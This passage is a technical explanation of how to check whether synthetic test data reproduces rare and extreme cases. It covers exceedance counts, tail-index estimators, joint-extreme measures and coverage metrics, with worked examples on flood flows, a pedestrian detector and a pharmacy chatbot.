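*Synthetic Data Blueprint (SDB)* (Pezoulas, Tachos and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that computes many of these scores for synthetic tables, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance. If a generator reproduced the flows in the flood-warning example perfectly but never produced the top 0.1%, which lie above 31.6, its KS statistic would be only 0.001. With 50,000 flows in each set, a KS statistic is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 0.0086. Each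 set would need about 3.7 million flows for a KS statistic of 0.001 to be significant.

The other two scores are little better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.00035 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. For a single quantity, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between values of the same rank. Here it is 0.06, or 3% of the average flow. A generator that added 0.06 to every flow would have the same distance, although its floods would be almost exactly right.

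The KS test is weak in the tail because it applies the same limit to the gap between distributions at every level, although chance variation is far larger in the middle. Between two sets of 50,000 records, a difference of 38 records is about a quarter of a standard deviation at the median but nearly four at the 99.9% point. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) gives an example with 20 observations in which the test does not reject the hypothesised distribution at the 10% level, even if the five largest all lie at or beyond the top of the range that distribution allows. *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2019) calls this insensitivity well known and proposes an alternative that is more sensitive to the tails. *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2012) reweights the gaps so that all parts of the distribution count equally.

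With 50,000 flows in each set, the ordinary KS test would not detect the missing floods in this example. Gu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as well suited to synthetic extremes, because it can detect large differences in the tail.

Pezoulas and colleagues' library also computes range coverage, the share of the real data's range that the synthetic data cover. The missing floods would lower this score sharply, but it depends only on the smallest and largest values, so one stray generated flow of 300 could restore it to 100%. The score is also very noisy for heavy-tailed data. Even if the developer compared two equally large sets of real flows, coverage would fall below one half about one time in five.

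Scores for probability forecasts have a similar weakness. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that two forecasts can have nearly the same average score but different tails. It cites *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019), which shows that, under certain conditions, no score for some tail properties gives its best average to the correct value alone.

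### Counting exceedances

The most direct check is to count exceedances. The developer chooses a threshold u, finds k_real exceedances among n_real real records and k_syn among n_syn synthetic ones, and computes

R = (k_syn / n_syn) / (k_real / n_real).

A ratio of 1 means the generator produces values above u as often as it should, and a ratio of 0.1 means it produces them a tenth as often.

In an invented audit, the developer of the flood-warning system sets the threshold at the 99.9% point of one sample of real flows. A fresh set of 50,000 real flows contains 50 exceedances, while 50,000 generated flows contain 12, so the ratio is 0.24. If the true frequencies were equal, each of the 62 exceedances would be as likely to come from one set as from the other. Chance would then produce a split at least this uneven about once in 800,000 audits. The logarithm of R has a standard error of about

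√(1/k_real + 1/k_syn),

which gives a 95% confidence interval for R of 0.13 to 0.45. The generator clearly produces too few large flows, although the difference of 38 records would contribute less than 0.001 to the KS statistic.

With only 5,000 records in each set, the developer might find 5 exceedances in the real data and 1 in the generated data. The ratio is even lower, at 0.2, but chance would produce a split this uneven 22% of the time, and the confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 1.7, so the comparison can't show whether the generator produces too few extreme values.

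Generating more data can help here because it removes the uncertainty on the synthetic side. If 500,000 generated flows contained 100 exceedances, the developer would expect one in every 5,000. The probability of five or more among 5,000 real flows would then be only about 0.4%. In the larger audit, even unlimited generated data would only narrow the interval to about 0.18 to 0.32, because the count of 50 real exceedances would still be subject to chance.

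An audit may also find no significant difference even when the true difference is large. For example, 45 synthetic exceedances against 50 real ones give a ratio of 0.9, but the interval extends down to 0.6, so the generator could be missing 40% of the large flows.

The threshold should come from real data, and the developer must apply the same value to both sets. If each set's threshold were its own 99.9% point, 0.1% of the records in each set would exceed it, and R would always be 1. A separate real sample is best for setting the threshold, because the counts in the two sets being compared can then vary freely. A small error in the estimated 99.9% point matters little, since it affects both counts. If the developer knows the level at which failures become dangerous, that level is a more useful threshold, as long as enough real records exceed it.

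The calculation assumes independent records, but high water lasts for days, so one flood can produce several exceedances. If the 50 real exceedances came from floods of about three records each, the upper end of the interval would rise from 0.45 to about 0.5. The conclusion would still hold, but a smaller shortage might no longer be significant. A developer who checks many quantities also has to allow for chance failures, because about five in 100 independent checks at the 5% level will fail even with a perfect generator.

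Researchers have already used exceedance counts on synthetic data. Lafon and colleagues counted generated floods on the Danube, and Aly and colleagues compared the shares of extreme flights. Gu and colleagues describe a similar measure in studies of wind and solar power, the coverage rate, which is the share of generated examples above a threshold, not divided by the real share. In their example, 8 of 100 generated wind speeds exceed the 99th percentile, which they take as a sign that the model produces too few extremes. But if that percentile comes from the real data, only 1% of real wind speeds exceed it, so the model produces eight times as many extremes as it should.

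### Comparing values of the same rank

A quantile plot shows how far values lie above the threshold, which an exceedance ratio does not measure. The developer sorts both sets and plots the largest generated value against the largest real one, the second largest against the second largest, and so on. If the distributions match, the points lie close to the diagonal. Logarithmic axes make the tail easier to see, and Huster and colleagues' log-log area summarizes the gaps on such a scale as a single number.

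In the audit, the twelfth-largest generated flow is just above 31.6. The twelfth-largest of 50,000 real flows would be about 65, so the plot would show the generated value at roughly half the real one. The plot can also show where the shortage begins without the developer having to choose a threshold in advance.

The plot's most extreme points are the least reliable, however. The fiftieth-largest real flow typically varies by about 7% from one sample to another, and the tenth-largest by about 16%. The largest flows in two real samples of the same size differ by more than a factor of two about 40% of the time. A developer who judges the plot by its last few points will often see a problem that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

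Lafon and colleagues made a logarithmic quantile plot of the largest tenth of 10,000 generated event sizes. The standard VAE's points strayed from the diagonal, while those of their extreme-value VAEs followed it. Gu and colleagues describe a quantile plot for generated wind maps, which compares how strongly extreme winds at pairs of places are linked. It showed that the generator underestimated the strongest links.

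### Comparing tail indexes

Two generators can produce the same number of exceedances and still have very different tails. If one generator halves every large flow, a generated flow exceeds 31.6 only when the real flow exceeds 63.2. This happens a quarter as often as a real flow exceeding 31.6, so 50,000 generated flows contain about 12 exceedances. A second generator also produces about 12, but its excesses follow the exponential tail from the earlier flood example. The table gives the expected results for 50,000 flows.

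| | Flows above 31.6 | True tail index | Average Hill estimate | Flows above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Large flows halved | 12 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| Exponential tail | 12 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.008 |

Above 100, the first generator produces a quarter as many flows as the real data contain, but the second produces only about one six-hundredth as many. The developer could make up for the first generator's shortfall by generating four times as many flows. The developer can tell the two generators apart by comparing the tail indexes.

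One way to do this is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses of each set over the same threshold. For k excesses y₁ to y_k, the fit chooses the tail index ξ and the scale σ that maximise the log-likelihood

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

The estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.21 for the 50 real exceedances and 0.29 for the 12 from the exponential generator. Even if the fits returned the true values, 0.5 and 0, the difference would be only 1.4 times its standard error. The data are therefore too few to show, with this method, that the generator's tail has the wrong shape, although they are enough to establish a shortage at 31.6.

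The Hill estimator is more precise for heavy tails. It averages the logarithms of the exceedances relative to the threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

The Hill estimator's standard error is about ξ/√k. For the 50 real exceedances, this is 0.07, a third of the generalized Pareto fit's standard error. If the Hill estimates were 0.50 and 0.24, as in the table, they would differ by about 2.6 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level.

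The Hill estimate is this precise because it makes a stronger assumption, that values above the threshold follow a Pareto distribution with no shift. It is always positive, which is why the exponential generator gets 0.24 instead of 0. It also depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. If the developer added 100 to every real flow, the true tail index would stay at 0.5, but the Hill estimate at the shifted threshold would fall to about 0.17. Both sets must therefore use the same zero. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) shifts each dataset so that its tail looks Pareto before testing whether two tail indexes are equal.

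The threshold is harder to choose for these fits than for a count. Raising it reduces the bias from values that do not yet follow the limiting distribution, but leaves fewer values to average, which increases the variance of the estimate. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence*, derive the best balance between bias and variance, but it depends on how fast the data approach their limiting tail, which a developer generally doesn't know. In practice, analysts often repeat the estimate at many thresholds and look for a range over which it hardly changes.

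Sometimes no range of thresholds gives a stable estimate of the tail index. Lafon and colleagues plotted the Hill estimate for 1,000 artificial values with a true tail index of 0.67 and found no clear plateau. When they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 250 training values, the estimated index was 0.78 with a threshold at the 80th percentile and 0.60 at the 90th. Only about 50 and 25 values exceeded these thresholds, so chance could easily explain the difference.

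The generator with halved flows shows that a correct tail index is not enough. A developer also needs the generator's extreme quantiles to equal those of the real data. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) formally distinguishes these two properties. If two distributions have equal tail indexes, their extreme quantiles are proportional, and the paper describes a separate test of whether the quantiles are equal.

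*Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance-Covariate Independence* (2026) tests whether the tail index varies with another variable, without estimating the index itself. In principle, the developer could pool the real and generated flows and use each flow's origin (real or generated) as that variable, but this would be a new use of the test.

Lafon and colleagues trained a VAE on real flow data from five Danube stations, and it learned a tail index of 0.22 for the total flow. An earlier study had estimated about 0.29 for the river's summer months, when the largest floods are more common. The difference could come from the season, so it does not show that the VAE was wrong.

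### Checking whether extremes occur together

All of these checks cover one variable at a time. Riasat (2026) proves in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* that matching the distribution of every variable exactly does not determine how the variables depend on each other. Ordinary correlation does not determine this either. Riasat shows that two models of dependence, the Gaussian copula and the t copula, can have the same correlation but very different joint extremes.

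A common measure of joint extremes is the probability that one quantity is extreme when another is:

χ(q) = P(Y is above its q point | X is above its q point).

For two rivers with a correlation parameter of 0.5, χ at the 99.9% point is about 5% under a Gaussian copula and about 30% under a t copula with three degrees of freedom. In 50,000 records, one river would flood at this level about 50 times. The other would also be flooding in two or three of those cases under the Gaussian copula and in about 15 under the t copula. A developer could detect that difference, but would need a much larger sample to distinguish 5% from 8%.

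Gu and colleagues also describe the extremal coefficient θ, which satisfies

P(X ≤ z and Y ≤ z) = P(X ≤ z)^θ

for a high level z that both quantities exceed equally often. It runs from 1, when extremes always coincide, to 2, when they are independent. As the level rises, χ approaches 2 − θ, so the two measures contain the same information. Researchers have used them to check generated wind speeds, wave heights and rainfall at different locations. *Measuring and testing tail equivalence* (2024) proposes a formal comparison of joint tails and applies it to stock returns in two recessions.

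To compute χ, the developer should use each dataset's own 99.9th percentiles, so that χ measures only whether extremes coincide, not how common they are in each dataset. Lafon and colleagues tested both on the Danube by counting how often values jointly exceeded thresholds taken from the real data. That count is closer to what a flood-warning developer needs, but a low count doesn't show whether the generated data has too few extremes or too few that coincide.

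Pairwise measures can miss problems that involve three or more quantities. Suppose that each of three real rivers floods, exceeding its 99.9% level, on 0.1% of days, half the time alone and half the time with both others. A generator might instead produce floods on exactly two rivers at a time, with each pair flooding on 0.05% of days. Each river would still flood on 0.1% of days, and χ would still be 50% for every pair. But 50,000 real records would contain about 25 floods on all three rivers at once, while the generated records would contain none. If the warning system fails only in such floods, the generated suite cannot reveal the failure. Gupta and Deo give a similar example of two reinsurance networks that match on single tails and on pairs but differ greatly in how often the whole network is in distress.

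The developer can count joint exceedances for larger groups, but 20 rivers form 1,140 groups of three, and large groups may have hardly any joint exceedances. It is more practical to start with the combinations the system under test is supposed to handle.

### How deep a check can reach

A sample of 50,000 real records contains about 50 values above the 99.9th percentile, 5 above the 99.99th and, on average, 0.5 above the 99.999th. Comparing synthetic records directly with this sample therefore gives little evidence about events rarer than about one in 10,000, however many synthetic records the developer generates. To get 50 real examples of a one-in-a-million event, the developer would need 50 million real records. The developer also can't train the generator on real records kept for the audit.

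The only way to go deeper is to assume a model for the real tail. If p_u is the share of real records above u, a generalized Pareto fit gives the estimate

P(X > x) = p_u · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

for levels beyond the data. The generator needs no such model, because the developer can sample it as often as necessary and count the results.

These estimates can be very uncertain. In the flood example, the correct fit gives a probability of one in a million for a flow above 1,000. With the scale unchanged, an estimated tail index one standard error too low (0.29) would give about 4 in 100 million, and one standard error too high (0.71) would give about 5 in a million. Chance variation in 50 real flows could therefore make a generator look adequate or badly deficient at this level.

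Gupta and Deo tested how much a tail model can help. They simulated a reinsurance network with 20 insurers and gave each method 1,000 observations. All 20 insurers were in distress together with a probability of 0.005, so a typical sample contained about five such events. Each method had to estimate the loss that each insurer would exceed in the worst tenth of those events. Gupta and Deo's method learned the directions of the 100 largest observations and assumed that their sizes followed a Pareto distribution. The largest error among the 20 insurers had a median of about 15%, compared with 25% when the few observed events were used directly. A t copula, which also models heavy tails, had an error of 47%.

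The simulated data satisfied the assumptions of Gupta and Deo's method but not those of the t copula. The experiment therefore supports using a tail model when its assumptions hold and shows that a wrong model can do worse than a few real observations.

### Checking inputs or severity

The developer also has to decide which quantity to check. An input feature, such as river flow, is convenient because the comparison doesn't involve the system under test, so it stays valid when the system changes. But the developer has to guess which features matter, and images and text may have no obvious ones.

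Alternatively, the developer can run the system on both real and synthetic inputs, give each outcome a severity score, and compare the scores. For the flood-warning system, the score could be the height of water that the system failed to predict. For a chatbot, it could be each prompt's elicitation score. The exceedance threshold is then a level of harm that the developer considers unacceptable.

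Generated inputs can pass the input check and still produce failures of different severity, because failures may depend on something the check left out. Suppose the real and generated sets each contain 50 flows above 31.6, but the warning system fails only when the water rises within an hour. If 10 of the real floods rise that fast and none of the generated ones do, the exceedance ratio is 1 for flow and 0 for severe errors. A difference of 10 to 0 would arise by chance about once in 500 audits. The severity scores would match if the full joint distribution of the inputs did, but no practical check covers all of that distribution for a complicated input.

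Gupta and Deo prove that when losses grow in proportion to the size of extreme inputs, a generator gives the right probabilities for all rare joint losses, in the limit, if and only if it has the right joint tail. Insurance losses can meet this condition, but a pedestrian detector's failure on a mattress does not.

Mismatched inputs can also be harmless. If the warning system handled every large flow correctly, generating too few of them would not change its severity scores. The developer could accept the test suite for that version, but a later version might fail on large flows.

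A severity check needs real inputs with known outcomes, and the developer must repeat it whenever the system changes. Real and generated results can also match even when the failures have different causes. If a detector fails badly on 50 real scenes because of unusual objects and on 50 generated ones because of blur, the ratio is 1, so the developer has to look at the failures as well as count them. Many severity scores also have a fixed maximum or only a few grades, which makes the Hill estimator unsuitable and may rule out a generalized Pareto fit, but exceedance ratios still work for these scores.

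Checking severity has a precedent in finance. Gu and colleagues describe a test of Tail-GAN, a generator of market scenarios, that ran the same trading strategies on real and synthetic prices and compared the size of the worst losses. The strategy corresponds to the system under test, and the loss to its severity score. The other uses described here come mainly from hydrology, climate science, energy and aviation. Applying these checks to a safety test suite for an AI system is a proposal, and none of these studies shows how well the checks would predict the failures that such a suite misses.

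## Checking for missing rare cases and known failures

Checks on extreme values would not reveal that a test suite contains nobody carrying a mattress, because a mattress may not be extreme on any measured quantity. Researchers usually measure the variety of generated data with recall or a similar score, which averages over all real examples, so a missing rare case hardly affects it. Developers have to look for rare cases separately, and can also test whether the suite reproduces past failures.

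### Precision, recall and related scores

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compares images by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed by a pretrained image classifier. Similar images should have embeddings that lie close together. The method centres a sphere on each real image and extends it to the third-nearest real image. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn in the same way around the generated images. Low precision means that many generated images look unrealistic, and low recall means that the generator misses part of the variety in the real images.

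Recall can be too high because of a few strange images. A generated image that resembles nothing else has distant neighbours, so its sphere is huge and may contain real images that the generator cannot produce. *Rarity Score* (2022), which proposes a measure of how uncommon a generated image is, describes this problem. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that adding the strangest generated images to a set raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms. Recall also depends little on how often each kind of image appears. On handwritten digits, it did not reflect the loss of variety until over 90% of the images showed a zero.

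Naeem and colleagues' own Coverage score draws the spheres around real examples, which include fewer outliers:

Coverage = share of real examples whose own sphere contains at least one generated example.

If the real and generated data follow the same distribution and each sphere reaches the k-th nearest neighbour, this score averages about 1 − 1/2^k, or 97% for k = 5. Adding strange images raised it by less than 2%, and it fell steadily as digits other than zero disappeared. A companion score, density, replaces precision. It counts how many real spheres contain each generated example and divides the average by k, so one real outlier with a huge sphere has little influence.

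Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, separate typical examples from outliers. Their α-precision is the probability that a generated example falls within the smallest region that holds a share α of the real data. For β-recall, let S_β be the smallest region that holds a share β of the generated data. Then

R_β = P(a real example lies in S_β),

and a perfect generator has R_β = β for every β.

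At β = 0.9, the region leaves out the least typical tenth of the generated data, so a real mattress scene would probably not count as covered even if the generator produced mattresses at the right frequency. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) describes an earlier measure that similarly leaves out the least probable 5%.

Alaa and colleagues also use their scores to discard poor synthetic examples. On records of COVID-19 patients, a model trained on the remaining examples performed slightly better than one trained on all of them. Filtering a test suite this way could remove valid rare cases, as the VAE filters could.

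### How a high score can hide a missing case

Recall, β-recall and Coverage are all averages over the real examples. If a case makes up one in 10,000 of them, leaving it out of the generated data entirely lowers the score by at most about 0.0001. Chance alone changes a Coverage score based on 10,000 real images by roughly 0.002.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) counts the generated examples in the sphere around each real example, up to a maximum of k. It then adjusts the average so that a score of 0.9 is equivalent to 90% good samples and 10% bad ones. This calibration makes the score easier to interpret, but a one-in-10,000 case still changes it by at most a few ten-thousandths.

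Coverage may not fall at all when a generator misses a rare case. Suppose 10,000 real scenes include one with a mattress, and the generator reproduces every ordinary scene at the right frequency but never a mattress. The sphere around the mattress scene reaches to its fifth-nearest real neighbour, and all five neighbours are ordinary scenes. Ordinary generated scenes are just as likely to be that close. With equal numbers of real and generated scenes, the sphere contains no generated scene only if the five nearest scenes are all real, which has a probability of 1/2^5, or 3%. The mattress scene therefore counts as covered 97% of the time, although the generator cannot produce one.

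For the sphere to contain only mattress scenes, the real data must include at least six of them, which would take about 60,000 real scenes on average. *CADMA* (2026) argues more generally that recall and Coverage reduce the question to geometry and can be too optimistic.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such scores on artificial data with known faults. Every score failed many of the checks, and they concluded that none is suitable for deciding whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Coverage passed both checks in which the generator gradually lost nine of ten clusters, but failed another in which it also added new ones. A version of β-recall averaged over all values of β failed all three, although Alaa and colleagues had found that it fell as digits disappeared. Even passing these checks is weak evidence about rare cases, because the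 missing clusters were common ones.

### When an embedding merges two cases

All these scores depend on the embedding. Naeem and colleagues scored the same generated digits with two embeddings. Density was 0.047 with a network trained on ordinary photographs and 0.491 with an untrained one. For generated recordings of spoken digits, recall rose from 0.029 to 0.572.

An embedding can also place a rare case among common ones. A mattress occupies a small part of a street scene, so the road, buildings and weather may largely determine which scenes count as similar. Räisä and colleagues tested an extreme version of this, in which real and generated data differed completely in one dimension and were identical in many others. None of the scores properly detected the difference. Using the pedestrian detector's own embedding would be risky too, because the detector classifies the mattress as part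 of a van and may give mattresses and vans similar embeddings.

The carmaker can test an embedding using only real images. It collects 50 scenes with mattresses, draws a sphere around each one using only the other mattress scenes as neighbours, and checks how many ordinary real scenes fall inside the spheres. If many do, the embedding does not separate mattress scenes from ordinary ones, and a high score on mattress scenes would be weak evidence that the generated test set covers them.

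Huang and colleagues point out that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group different errors on the same topic. Their system adds a description of how the model's answer differed from the correct one before computing the embedding. This separates failures that testers have already found, but it can't show which failures the test suite is missing.

### Counting the cases that have names

The simplest check is to list the known rare cases and count each one in the real and generated data. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, flag every category that appears in a real data table but not in its synthetic version. Combinations need counting too, because a test set may contain both night scenes and mattresses but no mattresses at night. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) measures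 coverage for each variable and every pair of variables, since an average can hide the largest differences.

A count of zero does not prove that the generator has lost a case. Suppose 50,000 real scenes contain five mattresses and 50,000 generated scenes contain none. If the true frequencies were equal, chance would put all five in the same set about 6% of the time. With 500,000 generated scenes and still no mattress, the probability that all five would be in the real set falls to about 6 in a million. The 95% interval for the real frequency is still wide, from 0.3 to 2.3 per 10,000 scenes.

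Checking a long list of cases produces false alarms, as exceedance checks on many quantities do. If each of 200 cases is expected to appear five times in the suite, even a perfect generator will omit one or two of them on average. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (2026) found that privacy checks could similarly fail on clean data when applied to each group separately. The carmaker can generate more scenes before it concludes that a case is missing.

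Nobody can inspect 500,000 scenes by hand, so the carmaker would use a classifier to find possible mattresses and have people check those scenes. If the classifier wrongly flags one scene in 1,000, people will need to check about 500 scenes. The carmaker should also run the classifier on real mattress scenes to find out how many it misses.

To check whether the generated mattresses are varied, which counts do not show, the carmaker can compute recall or Coverage on the rare case alone. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed recall for individual kinds of image and found it was very low for lemons and broccoli. Both had good scores on FID, a widely used measure that compares the means and spreads of the embeddings. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) recommends computing such scores separately for each subgroup.

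With 50 real mattress scenes, k = 5 and an embedding that separates mattress scenes from ordinary ones, expected Coverage depends strongly on how many mattress scenes the generator produces. The table assumes that the generated mattress scenes are as varied as the real ones.

| Mattress scenes among 500,000 generated scenes | Expected Coverage of the 50 real mattress scenes |
|---|---|
| 50, the real frequency | 97% |
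| 5, a tenth of the real frequency | 40% |
| 0 | 0% |

If the carmaker instead asks a conditional generator for exactly 50 mattress scenes, the score measures only their variety and no longer their frequency.

### Estimating what nobody has named

Counting by name cannot find a kind of scene that is not on the list. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the total frequency of such kinds. If n examples include n₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the probability that the next example is of a new kind is about

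n₁ / n.

For example, people might record the most unusual object in each of 50,000 real scenes and find 60 kinds that appear once and 20 that appear twice. The estimate is 60/50,000, or 0.12%, so about one scene in 830 will show something new. An approximate 95% interval is

(n₁ ± 1.96√(n₁ + 2n₂)) / n,

where n₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice. Here it runs from 0.08% to 0.16%.

For generated scenes, the same formula estimates how often the generator would still produce a new kind of scene. If only six kinds appeared exactly once among 50,000 generated scenes, the estimate would be 0.012%. The generator would then be close to running out of new kinds, while real roads would still have many more. The birthday-paradox test also measures how limited a generator's output is, but it counts near-identical images instead of kinds.

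A more direct method is to label a fresh sample of real scenes and count those whose kind does not appear in the suite. If 30 of 20,000 scenes meet this condition, about 0.15% of real scenes belong to kinds missing from the suite, with a confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.21%. The result depends on how finely people divide the kinds. If they label every mattress, surfboard and wardrobe as "large object", one generated surfboard makes the whole group look covered. The estimate also does not measure severity, and most of the missing kinds may be harmless.

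### Recovering known failures

A developer with records of past incidents can test the suite more directly by keeping those failures out of the generator's training data, building the suite as usual, and counting how many kinds of these failures the suite reproduces.

The carmaker might have 20 kinds of recorded failure. Before training the generator, it removes the footage of these incidents, including neighbouring frames and near-copies. It can leave in mattress scenes that the detector handled correctly, since ordinary footage would contain them. It also decides in advance what counts as a match. A generated image of a person behind a mattress would count only if the detector missed the person for the same reason as in the recorded failure. The carmaker has to run the version of the detector that originally failed, because a later version may no longer have the problem.

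If the suite recovers 12 of the 20 kinds, the recovery rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. Even if it recovered all 20, the lower limit would be 83%. Recovering 60 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 50% to 70%.

The result is hard to interpret without the size of the suite. If each kind of failure occurs in one in 10,000 real scenes, a random sample of 10,000 real scenes would contain 63% of the kinds on average. Recovering 12 of 20 kinds with 10,000 generated scenes would then be about as good as testing on the same number of real scenes. Recovering 12 with 100,000 generated scenes would be poor, because a real sample of that size would almost certainly contain all 20.

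The interval is also based on the assumption that the 20 failures are a random sample of all the kinds that matter. Known failures are usually the ones that happen more often or are easier to notice, which probably also makes them easier to recover. For example, suppose 100 kinds of failure each occur in one in 10,000 scenes and another 100 each occur in one in a million. After 100,000 scenes on the road, the carmaker would know of practically all the first 100 but only about ten of the others. A suite of 30,000 scenes from a perfect generator would then recover 87% of the known kinds and 3% of the unknown ones.

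Developers also write labels and choose generator settings with past incidents in mind, which can make those incidents easier to recover even after footage of them is removed from training. Developers can reduce this problem by building the test suite first and then checking whether it covers failures that people report later. Those failures would still tend to be the more common ones.

### The order of the checks

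For an image or tabular suite, the overall scores are a reasonable place to start because they take little work. A low score is a reason to improve the generator before going further, but the later checks are still needed if the score is high. The developer can then count the named cases and run exceedance checks on important numerical quantities. If the counts look right, the developer can test the embedding, measure Coverage on the rare cases, and label a fresh real sample to look for missing kinds of cases. The recovery test takes the most work and comes last, although the developer must set the incidents aside before training begins.

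Synthetic tables also need a check that their rare records are possible. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) gives an example with columns for the masses, distances and forces in a simple physical system. One method, SMOTE, scored well on the usual metrics, but its synthetic records broke most of the physical laws that link the columns.

For a prompt suite, starting with the counts makes more sense. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, list measures of text variety, such as the similarity between generated texts and the share of distinct words. These describe only the generated texts, so they can't reveal that a kind of real question is missing. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* labels each prompt by subject, type of task and cognitive complexity. The pharmacy from the earlier example could add labels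 for wording and missing information, then count short questions that omit the medicine or the child's weight.

The pharmacy would next label a fresh sample of real customer questions and look for kinds missing from the test suite. It would also ask the chatbot each risky question many times. The recovery test is harder when the generator is a prompted language model, since the pharmacy can't remove old incidents from the training data of a model another company built. It would have to use incidents from after that model's training data ended, and keep them out of the instructions it gives the generator.

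### What to do when a check fails

The repairs differ in whether they add missing cases and in whether the developer can still estimate a failure rate.

| Repair | Effect on coverage | Effect on the failure-rate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Add real incidents | Adds those incidents, but few variations on them | Too high unless the developer reports them separately or knows their real frequency |
| Oversample with weights | Adds more examples of cases the generator can already produce | Correct for known cases if their real frequencies are known |
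| Retrain on the tail | Can restore a missing case that has real examples | Needs new counts and weights |
| Search for failures | Finds failures faster, but only among inputs the generator can produce | Cannot provide a rate without known selection probabilities |

Adding real incidents is the only one of these repairs certain to put a known failure in the suite. Those incidents can then no longer be used to test the generator, so the developer should finish the recovery test first or keep some incidents back.

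Oversampling is less useful if the generator produces little variety within a label. Bi and colleagues note that conditional diffusion models have a guidance setting that makes examples match the requested label more closely but reduces variation within it.

To retrain on a missing category, Yavo and colleagues freeze roughly 60–80% of the generator's early layers and train the rest on the real rows that contain the category. They add the resulting examples to the suite and leave the original generator unchanged. TailBooster similarly trains additional generators on extreme records. But if there are only five real examples to train on, the generated ones may be close copies of them.

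The method of Yavo and colleagues also includes a privacy filter that can reduce coverage. It draws a sphere around each real record out to its second-nearest neighbour and treats any synthetic record inside a sphere as unsafe. With k = 2, the Coverage score counts a real record as covered when a synthetic record falls inside that same sphere. Unusual real records have the largest spheres, so strict filtering is especially likely to remove the synthetic records near them. The filter allows some unsafe records to remain, but the developer still needs to repeat the counts after using it.

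Weighting by class, as in the earlier fog example, can correct the failure rate after oversampling. Suppose the carmaker's repaired suite contains 9,000 ordinary scenes and 1,000 mattress scenes, and the detector fails on 9 of the ordinary ones and 200 of the others. The raw failure rate is 2.09%. Mattresses make up 10% of the suite but 0.01% of real scenes, so each mattress scene gets the weight

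0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001.

Each ordinary scene has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11. The 200 mattress failures then count as 0.2 failures, and the 9 ordinary failures count as 10. The corrected rate is 10.2 in 10,000, or 0.102%, about a twentieth of the raw rate.

The correction also makes the mattress failures easy to miss, because they contribute only 2% of the total. The carmaker should report them separately, along with their severity. A 20% failure rate on a scene that occurs once in 10,000 means one such failure per 50,000 scenes, or 20 a day if its cars meet a million scenes a day.

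This figure is uncertain mainly because the real frequency of mattresses is estimated from only five in 50,000 scenes. Allowing for this, the range is about one failure in 150,000 scenes to one in 21,000, and generating more mattresses would not narrow it. The range assumes that the detector fails as often on real mattresses as on generated ones. Bi and colleagues cite work that found badly miscalibrated confidence intervals when analysts treated synthetic data as real, because doing so ignored the generator's errors.

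If prompt developers add questions after seeing the results, they also can no longer compare failure rates between rounds. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a suite that aims to keep 65% of its prompts the same between rounds and refreshes the rest. The developers fix the core set before each evaluation and do not change it in response to a model's performance.

### What the documentation should say about the tail

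No known standard or official guidance from 2025 or 2026 requires or recommends that developers document the tail of a synthetic test set. A user of the carmaker's suite would still need to know where and when the carmaker recorded the training footage, how many scenes that footage contained, and which filters the carmaker applied afterwards. The carmaker should also document that direct comparison with 50,000 real scenes provides little evidence about cases rarer than about one in 10,000.

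For each named rare case, the documentation should give the real and generated counts and list the source, whether the original generator, a repair or a real incident. It should also list the cases still missing and give the estimated share of real scenes whose kind does not appear in the suite. If it reports recall or Coverage, it should include the embedding and the value of k.

A report of the recovery result should include its confidence interval, the size of the suite and how the carmaker chose the failures. "12 of 20 known kinds of failure recovered with 10,000 scenes (95% interval 36% to 81%)" is much more informative than "validated against known incidents".

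The documentation should also state whether the suite can be used to estimate a failure rate. If so, the documentation should include the weights and the real frequencies they are based on. If the carmaker found the scenes by searching for failures, a warning would keep readers from mistaking the share of failed tests for a failure rate.
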